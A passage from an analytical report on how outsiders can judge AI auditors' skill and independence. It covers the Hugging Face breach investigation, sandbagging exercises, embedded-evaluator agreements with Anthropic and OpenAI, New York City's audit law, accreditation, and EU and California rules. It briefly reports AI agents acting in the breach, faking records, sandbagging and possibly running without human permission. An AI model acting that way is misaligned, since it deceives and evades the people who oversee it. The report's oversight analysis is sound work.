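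Incidents are the most visible check on auditors, but they are weak evidence about an auditor who had given no verdict on the system involved. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An audit of OpenAI's products would probably not have covered it. METR had given a more general warning in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The breach bore out this warning, but a warning about the whole industry is easier to get right than a verdict on one system. Even Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her account of the breach *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

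Repeating an audit tests its findings more directly. During their second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the attack their records covered. They took 15 messages about the attack and traced only three to the agent responsible. OpenAI searched again and traced six. It then checked about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. This confirmed the investigators' warning that their records were missing most of the activity, and OpenAI then gave them the larger set of records. However, only OpenAI, the organisation under investigation, could repeat the check.

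OpenAI published its own account of the breach on the same day the investigators published theirs. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, but OpenAI had used their findings in its analysis and supplied the records behind both accounts. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had relied on separate evidence.

An independent team needs the same model and settings to replicate a test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published scores they collected lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Nobody can replicate the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI shut down the main model after the breach and restricted access to it, including for its own researchers. Even the investigators could not rerun some of their earlier analyses on the full set of records.

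Criticism comes faster. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the team was too small, the seven questions were too narrow and OpenAI had too much control over redactions. Several objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which it had taken part, and one asked whether the investigators could have used another company's models. One critic praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms, which suggests that readers can separate the quality of auditors' work from the conditions they worked under when a report describes those conditions.

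The critics could not say whether the findings were right, because none of them had seen the records. Much of their evidence came from the investigators' own admissions, including a footnote about the charitable summaries. Mother Jones also quoted the passage about unreliable agents and concluded, "It's not exactly a complete study." A team that disclosed less about its methods would have given critics less to quote. If readers punish candour in this way, auditors will learn to admit less, and critics will have less evidence.

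Auditors can also correct themselves. The investigators first took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An early search for deception missed the faked entries, but a later one found them in at least 96 records. They made these corrections in drafts that only OpenAI had read, so changing their minds was relatively easy. Withdrawing a published verdict would probably be harder, since the Zurich students clung to poor evidence when they were observed.

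### Errors that never surface

Most of these routes expose missed flaws more often than false alarms, since companies tend to change or withhold systems that fail audits. In the first phase of the sandbagging exercise, the testers made four mistakes, three of which were flagging models that were not sandbagging. After an ordinary audit, only the fourth mistake, missing a sandbagging model, could have led to an incident.

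The resulting record can rank auditors in the wrong order. Suppose three auditors each examine 100 flawed and 100 sound systems, 30% of missed flaws lead to an incident, and no false alarm is ever discovered.

| Auditor | Flaws missed | False alarms | All errors | Errors that become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| Alarmist | 10 | 60 | 70 | 3 |
| Fails every system | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

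The most accurate auditor has the worst public record. Asking auditors to demonstrate each flaw would help less when they suspect that a model is hiding an ability. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid alarmist auditors, but for the same reason they would avoid an accurate auditor if their product were bad.

Developers replace their models within months, so flaws that auditors missed have less time to come to light. If a missed flaw has a 3% chance of causing an incident in each month of use, the chance that it causes one is 17% within six months and 52% within two years. Once the developer has withdrawn the old model, nobody can audit it again.

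Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models with planted flaws, so a new team can take the same test next year, although by then it may already know what the flaws are.

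## What AI auditors publish today and the proposals to change it

An auditor's reputation depends on what others can see of its work, and AI audit contracts usually set that in advance. Auditors who work with the largest developers now publish most of their verdicts. They publish less about their methods because companies can keep evidence confidential. Hardly any contracts provide for a later check.

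### Minimum conditions and conflicts of interest

Several evaluators follow AEF-1, the voluntary 2025 standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. They publish their findings with answers to a list of questions about their access, time, conflicts of interest and the company's control over their work. The answers help readers decide how much to rely on a verdict, but not whether it is right.

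SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Under AEF-1, an assessment often needs at least 20. NPR reports that OpenAI had agreed to five, and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A reader who knows this won't take the absence of a finding as strong evidence that the model is safe, or a missed danger as strong evidence that SecureBio lacks skill. But the disclosure doesn't show how the team used its four days, so it would excuse a careless team equally well.

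Published results help specialists more. SecureBio (2026) reported that it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and that the model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. A specialist can see that the knowledge tests are becoming too easy and that SecureBio needs to develop the practical ones. For a later model, SecureBio published both a short summary, the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and a full report.

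The AEF-1 standard is weaker on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that one question covers only staff who work for the audited company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so a candid auditor can make up for the gap. AEF-1 also requires auditors to disclose relevant conflicts in general, but no specific question would prompt a less candid auditor to mention job talks.

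AEF-1 bars an audited company from controlling its auditor, but only requires the auditor to disclose a stake held by one of the company's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An auditor with this kind of tie would have a reason to exaggerate the audited company's flaws, while one hoping for a job there would have a reason to overlook them.

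METR is unusually frank about its conflicts of interest. According to NPR, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. A strict ban on past ties could therefore make auditors more independent but less expert.

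In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for stronger terms. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and have funding that continues after an unflattering report. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and public safety. The most useful demand for judging evaluators' skill is that companies let them share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company employees. Readers could then compare these conclusions before any incident occurs.

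### What METR could publish about four companies

In early 2026 METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could not veto the public report, although METR had needed a company's approval to publish under some earlier agreements.

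Any company could still leave the pilot, until it approved the use of its non-public information, without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company began and withdrew. If companies withdraw when an evaluator finds something serious, the evaluator's best work will be missing from its public record.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises are sensible for an organisation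 that needs companies to keep working with it, but they leave outsiders with less evidence for judging METR's work.

In its November report on Anthropic, METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR: "Some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted." Anthropic had removed METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Other researchers can compare METR's estimate with their own, but if the numbers differ, they can't find the step in the reasoning that caused the difference.

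### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

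Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights to publish.

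This gives an evaluator a strong reason to impress Anthropic, whose staff are better judges of technical work than most readers. The tiers will reward expertise if staff promote evaluators for finding real flaws, but caution if they promote those who cause the least trouble. Outsiders can't tell which evaluators Anthropic is promoting, because those in the lowest tier need permission to publish the work Anthropic judges them on.

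Accenture's role is less clear. When Anthropic announced in September that staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside the company, NPR reported that they would have employee-like access. By October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found no mention of this potential conflict of interest in the two companies' press releases. The arrangement would not meet the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture's evaluators may well be skilled, but a reader could attribute a favourable verdict either to what they found or to Accenture's business with Anthropic.

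### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report. Reuters reported in October that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

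On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different scope:

- Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to work against the company, whether testing or internal use shows them doing so, and whether monitoring would catch it. Apollo will publish two reports.
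- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, for misconduct that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is still under negotiation.
- Transluce will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests. The two organisations intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
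- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

OpenAI says assessors can publish once it has redacted confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, the most detailed that thezvi quotes, Apollo may explain how removing confidential evidence affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

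Under the rule on conversations, the company can decide whether the results of an interview count as evidence, so skill at interviewing employees does less for an auditor's public reputation. Similarly, Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, so a brilliant test of one could raise its standing only inside OpenAI. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who can recognise good technical work but have less reason to welcome findings that would embarrass the company.

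| Audit | Control over publication | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | No company approval, but companies control their non-public information | Only those METR judged highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic | No company veto over findings, and narrowly defined redactions | METR may question them in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | Not announced |
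| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Broad summary only, and OpenAI may redact | METR and Redwood could not disclose them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain their effect on its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No public results about internal-only models | Not announced |

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

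In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access.

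Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He said that OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three over how they shared information with outside safety researchers, and thezvi expects the dismissals, justified or not, to make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

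OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no accepted standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment.

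The reply is partly fair, because a focused question can be a better test of skill than vague permission to look around. METR was free to choose its own searches within a large training run, which is a demanding task that takes skill. But the lack of an accepted standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised, or less than Anthropic had given METR a month before.

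None of these agreements, as the companies and auditors have described them, has a second team repeat the work on the same version of a model. METR tentatively plans another assessment of several companies in late 2026. Its first report predicted that AI agents running without permission would become substantially harder to stop within months, so the next assessment would partly check that forecast. But METR would be checking its own work, and the models will have changed.

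Companies sometimes correct their own earlier findings, which gives readers something to check an audit against. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against bioweapons research had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded a verdict of its own from February. Readers could compare the correction with an outside reviewer's opinion of the original verdict only if that opinion was public, and the reviewer would deserve blame only if it had been able to see the problem.

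### Pledges and secret reviews in Washington

The White House also obtained a voluntary pledge of outside audits in September 2026. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document in which the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The steps that NPR describes don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so a company could keep the pledge without making them public. OpenAI told ITPro that its November agreements support its commitments under the pledge.

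The federal government also reviews new models itself. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may give it access up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government kept the criteria confidential, and that neither side has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. Without these disclosures, outsiders can't judge the reviewers' skill. If a model later causes harm, they won't know whether the reviewers missed the danger, reported it without effect or never saw the model.

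De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades the government published the technical thresholds at which its controls applied, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model. The public would then know what the reviewers were looking for, a necessary first step in judging whether they missed it.

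### Compulsory publication in New York City

New York City has required some employers to publish summaries of AI audits since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank candidates for a job or promotion, if the software largely replaces human judgement. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias at least once a year and post a summary of the results on their website.

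The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rate at which the software selected people of each sex and race. It must also give an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a bad result can keep using the software.

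Under the city's rules, auditors are not independent if they helped develop, sell or use the software, worked for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor. The rules don't require auditors to have any qualifications, and employers don't have to post the auditor's name.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires. The other employers may have been following the law, since an employer can decide that its software doesn't replace enough human judgement to be covered. They call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

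For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about the law to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. The review was in effect a back-check of the department's inspections, not of the bias audits.

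The law has probably done little to make auditors more expert. It requires a checklist audit, in which calculating the ratios takes only arithmetic once someone has the data. Judging whether the data are representative takes more skill, but readers get only a short description of the source. A good auditor and a poor one would usually post the same numbers, and readers may not know who produced them. Because readers learn almost nothing about an auditor's ability from these results, the law's failure doesn't show that publishing more demanding work would fail too.

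### Full reports or summaries

A summary lets outsiders compare an auditor's verdict with other verdicts and with later events. A full report is the quickest public signal of skill, because specialists can judge the methods immediately. Auditors who know rivals will read their methods also have a reason to study before the audit, not just after an incident.

When publishing a full audit report would spoil a test or reveal dangerous information, a few specialists could read it in confidence and publish their opinion on whether the methods are sound. This requires reviewers who don't compete with the auditor or work for the audited company, and there are few of them.

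### Private reports to regulators

A regulator that received auditors' full reports could see evidence that companies want to keep from competitors. If it received reports from several auditors on similar systems, it could also compare the auditors' skill better than any client could. But the public would learn how skilled the auditors are only if the regulator published its own assessments, or if people could see which auditors it kept using.

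Private reporting gives auditors less reason to appear competent to the public, and may give them more reason to appear competent to the regulator. Whether they learn more as a result depends on the regulator's own expertise. Officials who can recognise a good test will reward good testing, but others may judge reports by their length or by how closely they agree with other reports.

### Releasing evidence later

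Many reasons for keeping audit evidence secret weaken over time. Details of an unreleased model are less useful to competitors after its release, and a description of a weakness is safer to publish once the company has fixed it. An auditor could publish the verdict at once and the evidence six months later. Readers could then compare the auditor's reasoning with what had happened since the verdict, which would help them tell a lucky verdict from a well-founded one.

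Readers would need to know that nobody had rewritten the report in light of later events. The auditor could publish the verdict along with a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. When the report came out, anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint.

A long delay in publishing audit results would make them much less useful as evidence of an auditor's skill, because skill at testing AI goes out of date quickly. A report on a two-year-old model may show little about what the auditor can do now. A five-year delay, like the one for the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts, would span many generations of AI models.

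### Naming the people who did the work

If reports name the evaluators and what each of them did, outsiders can follow a person's record from one organisation to another. People in this field move often, so an organisation's past successes may be the work of staff who have left. Names also make conflicts of interest easier to find. Bak-Coleman compared a Transluce report on GPT-4o with the personal website of one of its authors and discovered that the author had earlier consulted for OpenAI.

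Financial auditing suggests that naming evaluators won't by itself improve their skill much, since American audits changed little in the first year after firms had to name the partner in charge. Naming can also expose a junior evaluator to blame for bad conditions that the organisation accepted, so reports would have to describe those conditions too.

### Assurance levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each audit with an AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, that describes how thorough the audit was and how much confidence it can support. AAL-1 covers time-limited audits of a single system, such as the few weeks of outside testing described earlier. At AAL-4, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most powerful models,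 and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

The label would let outsiders learn the conditions of the audit, and so how much a right or wrong verdict reveals about the auditor. Suppose half of audits are thorough and half are rushed. Skilled auditors are right 90% of the time in thorough audits and 70% in rushed ones, while less skilled auditors are right 60% of the time in both. If outsiders can't tell which audits were rushed, training that adds five percentage points of accuracy would raise an auditor's reputation by 0.012 per checked verdict. With the label, it would raise it by 0.013 on average.

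Labelling has a small direct gain and would have a larger effect by changing which audits take place. Training is worth 0.020 per checked verdict in the thorough audits and 0.005 in the rushed ones, so auditors would have much more reason to learn if the label led investors or regulators to insist on thorough audits. But the company decides how much access to give, so a low level may reflect its reluctance rather than the auditor's limits. An auditor could also follow every step required for a high level and still choose poor tests.

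### A public accuracy record for each auditor

A list of each auditor's checked verdicts, with the number that proved right, would give outsiders the most direct evidence of skill, but it would take a long time to become reliable. If an auditor gives ten verdicts a year and someone checks three, a skilled auditor who is right 90% of the time will get all three right in 73% of years, and an auditor who is right 60% of the time will do so in 22%. If readers start with even odds that an auditor is skilled, and conclude that the auditor is probably skilled only after a perfect year, they will misjudge about a quarter of auditors. After three years, with nine verdicts checked, they will still misjudge about one in seven.

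The record would also need to show how each check came about, because a count of incidents alone makes alarmist auditors look better than they are. Retesting a random sample of both passes and failures would solve this if companies kept old versions of their models and gave a second team access to them. The record should also list the verdicts that nobody could check, so that readers can see whether an auditor has avoided being tested.

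Auditors could build a record faster through exercises on models with planted flaws. An auditor who examined 20 such models a year would soon have a longer record than one who waited for incidents, but it would measure only skill at finding the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

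## Accreditation and supervision of AI auditors

A published record shows how good an auditor is only after years of checked verdicts. Accreditation is quicker because an authorised body examines the auditor beforehand and formally recognises it as competent to do a stated kind of audit. Clients then have to trust one accreditor instead of judging every auditor themselves.

### Who approves whom

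ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, for example by assessing risks and making someone responsible for them. A company that wants proof that it meets the standard hires a certification body, such as BSI (the British Standards Institution), to audit it and issue a certificate. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), assesses the certification body. BSI also has approval from UKAS's American and Dutch counterparts, according to BSI (2026). Accreditation bodies review one another under international agreements so that a certificate from one country counts in others.

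Accreditors can approve people as well as firms. In August 2026 UKAS accredited a company to certify individuals who audit against ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). Auditors keep a personal certificate when they change employers, while a firm may keep its accreditation for a while after the people who earned it have left. But a personal certificate doesn't show how much time and access its holder will get on a particular audit. An organisation can also own a whole scheme (the requirements, the tests and the certificate) and authorise other firms to audit under it.

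Assessors usually start with documents. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses the form in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), where a certification body lists its documents against each requirement and assessors add their findings. Assessors also watch the body's auditors at work with a client, which is called a witnessed audit. These steps show whether auditors are qualified and follow sound procedures, but rarely whether a verdict was right.

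Under international rules, accreditation must be renewed at least every five years, with further assessments in between, and an accreditor can suspend or withdraw it at any time. A change in the standard also requires a new check. After a new standard for certifiers of privacy management came out in 2025, UKAS's *F660 Transition Requirements and Gap Analysis* (2026) gave bodies that UKAS had already accredited until the end of 2026 to show where they fell short and how they would meet the new requirements.

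### The rules for certifying AI management

An older standard covers certifiers of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* lists the AI-specific additions as competence, impartiality, audit time and the audit process. According to BSI, the standard specifies how much expertise each role needs, because the market is so new.

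UKAS had to build up its own expertise before it could assess that of others. It reports that it set up a technical advisory committee to define good certification and brought in outside experts. It has now finished a pilot programme. Unaccredited firms can still sell audits against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has warned of a "wild west" of such providers, though it has a commercial interest in giving that warning.

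ISO/IEC 42006 will probably raise the skill of ordinary certification firms more than that of the evaluators who test the most powerful models. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how a company manages AI, mostly through documents and interviews. It is closer to a checklist audit than to a search for dangerous abilities in a model, although auditors do need knowledge to judge whether a company's risk assessment is sound.

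### A floor on competence or a signal of excellence

Most accreditation certifies only that an auditor meets a minimum standard, so clients can't tell an auditor that barely passed from one that passed easily. Suppose an accreditor gives each auditor ten AI models, some with planted flaws, and counts how many the auditor classifies correctly. The figures below give the chance of passing, and the gain is the increase in that chance when training raises an auditor's accuracy by five percentage points.

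| Auditor's accuracy | Passes if 7 of 10 are needed | Gain from training | Passes if 9 of 10 are needed | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 13 points | 5% | 4 points |
| 75% | 78% | 10 points | 24% | 13 points |
| 90% | 99% | 1 point | 74% | 18 points |

With the lower pass mark, the badge gives the best auditors almost no reason to improve. The higher mark rewards the best auditors most, but many weak auditors won't try for it because they have so little chance of passing. It would also shut out most middling auditors in a field that is already short of people.

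Accreditation also changes how much reputation auditors gain from training when their verdicts are published. In the earlier example, half of auditors were right 90% of the time and half 60%, and training was worth 0.020 of reputation per checked verdict. If clients know that an auditor has passed an exam with the lower pass mark, they put the chance that it is skilled at 0.72, and training is still worth 0.020. With the higher pass mark, they put the chance at 0.94, and training is worth only 0.008. A hard exam therefore gives auditors a strong reason to learn before they pass it but weakens their reason to learn afterwards, unless they have to sit it again.

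Without accreditation, cheaper, unskilled rivals may drive skilled auditors out of the market. Suppose a skilled audit costs $150,000 to do and is worth $200,000 to the client, while an unskilled one costs $40,000 and is worth $50,000. If half of auditors are skilled and clients can't tell which, clients will pay at most the average value, $125,000, so skilled auditors lose money and leave. Accreditation that only skilled auditors can get lets them charge enough to stay in business. "The Market for Lemons" (Akerlof, 1970) describes the same problem with used cars, where sellers of good cars withdraw because buyers can't recognise them.

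The protection works only if clients want accuracy or the law makes them buy accredited audits. Even then, if clients choose the cheapest accredited auditor, auditors will aim only for the minimum standard. If clients instead use accreditation to draw up a shortlist and then compare published work, auditors who already exceed the minimum still gain by learning.

A second, higher certification could reward auditors who exceed the minimum standard, but current proposals for one apply to AI systems rather than auditors. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of a California bill defined an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the minimum. The legislature dropped that standard before passing the law. No scheme in force grades auditors above the pass mark.

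### Notified bodies in the European Union

Under EU product law, a notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private firm, that a member state has authorised to check products before sale. For the AI Act, a national authority assesses the organisation, often relying on an accreditation certificate. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval.

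Most makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk may assess their own systems. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance or infer emotions. A notified body reviews the maker's technical documents and quality management, and sometimes the model and its data. *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo on audit rules, explains that the body also returns for periodic audits.

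The EU has moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so firms that trained staff for the original deadline must wait another 16 months for compulsory work. The delay weakens the reward for early investment but gives slower firms time to hire and train. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the Dutch accreditation council has accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess biometric AI. By October 2026, neither DEKRA nor BSI had announced that it was a notified body under the Act.

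The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most of the largest developers have signed, sets criteria for outside evaluators but does not accredit them. Under the code, evaluators should know the relevant risk and have experience testing models, and developers should give them enough access and not interfere. Developers should include the evaluators' results in a report to the European Commission or explain why they have none. The developer chooses the evaluator and first judges whether it is qualified, so an evaluator has more reason to convince developers of its skill than to convince the public.

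### Private schemes

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, owns a scheme called AIUC-1. It covers individual agents, such as a customer service bot, and involves thousands of attempts to make the agent misbehave. According to Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised to audit under the scheme, AIUC runs the technical tests, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects and reports other evidence, such as settings and logs.

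The accounting firm Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026. It then audited Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, while AIUC watched, and became fully accredited in November, according to Sensiba (2026). Watching an audit is a better test than reviewing documents because the auditors have to do real work. But AIUC does the most skill-sensitive part, trying to break the AI agent, itself. Sensiba's accreditation is therefore evidence only that it can gather and judge records. The witnessed audit also doesn't show how Sensiba works when nobody is watching.

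Insurance might improve auditors' skill more than certification does. If AIUC pays claims on agents it has certified, it loses money when flaws it missed lead to claims, so it has a reason to improve its tests whether or not anyone publishes the results. The audit firms don't have this financial incentive unless their contracts create one.

BSI announced three schemes in October 2026. One is a pilot assessment of high-risk biometric systems, which can help companies prepare but can't replace a notified body's certificate. Another measures the performance of finished applications built on language models, including whether their answers are correct and whether they produce abusive text. The third examines how a company manages the risks of one product, and leads to a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust. The application tests probably demand more technical skill. Their clients get a report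 on strengths and weaknesses instead of just a mark, but the report builds BSI's public reputation only if clients share it.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's government treats certifying or registering individual professionals as the most promising first step. A consortium is to prepare for this by drafting a code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurance work requires. A profession can train and expel its members, which isn't possible with a certificate for a single standard. Deciding what to teach is difficult while test methods are changing so quickly.

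### California's register and its verification organisations

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One creates a register. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI rules must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A test that only measures what a model can do probably doesn't count as such an audit.

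To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, any accreditations, and a description of its procedures, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to take an exam. The state publishes this information with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. The published descriptions will let specialists compare auditors' stated methods, though auditors may redact trade secrets. New York City's employers publish less than this about their auditors.

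Anyone may report misconduct. The state keeps each report for as long as the auditor stays registered and for ten years afterward. It can investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case for prosecution. Before removal, the auditor gets a chance to contest it or fix the problem. The law doesn't require the state to publish complaints, so a client could hire an auditor without knowing about earlier ones. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting many of the requirements, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them.

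Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, which would let an investigator re-examine a result after an incident. The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than AEF-1's questions in one respect: nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the audited company. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

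The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the state must write the criteria and the procedures for suspending a designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and test methods, and the audited company may pay them as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state must consider suspending an organisation for conduct that casts doubt on its competence, among other grounds. Designated organisations report every year on their methods and funding, but not on how often their verdicts proved right.

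No company has to hire a designated organisation for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may take such an audit into account, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives developers a mild reason to choose a designated organisation, which in turn gives auditors a reason to qualify.

Other states have gone less far. Fathom (2026), which promotes verification organisations, reports that Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 ordering a study of them, and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot. An Ohio bill would have the attorney general license these organisations, and would make it harder to sue the makers of systems that a licensed organisation had verified. It has been in committee since February, according to BillTrack50.

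In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill in June that would require audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would license competing verifiers. The government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field", according to Fathom (2026). Of these measures, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to tying an auditor's approval to later checks. The government would still need a way to tell an unlucky verifier from a bad one, since a skilled auditor who is right 90% of the time will also sometimes miss things.

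### Proposals for a supervisor

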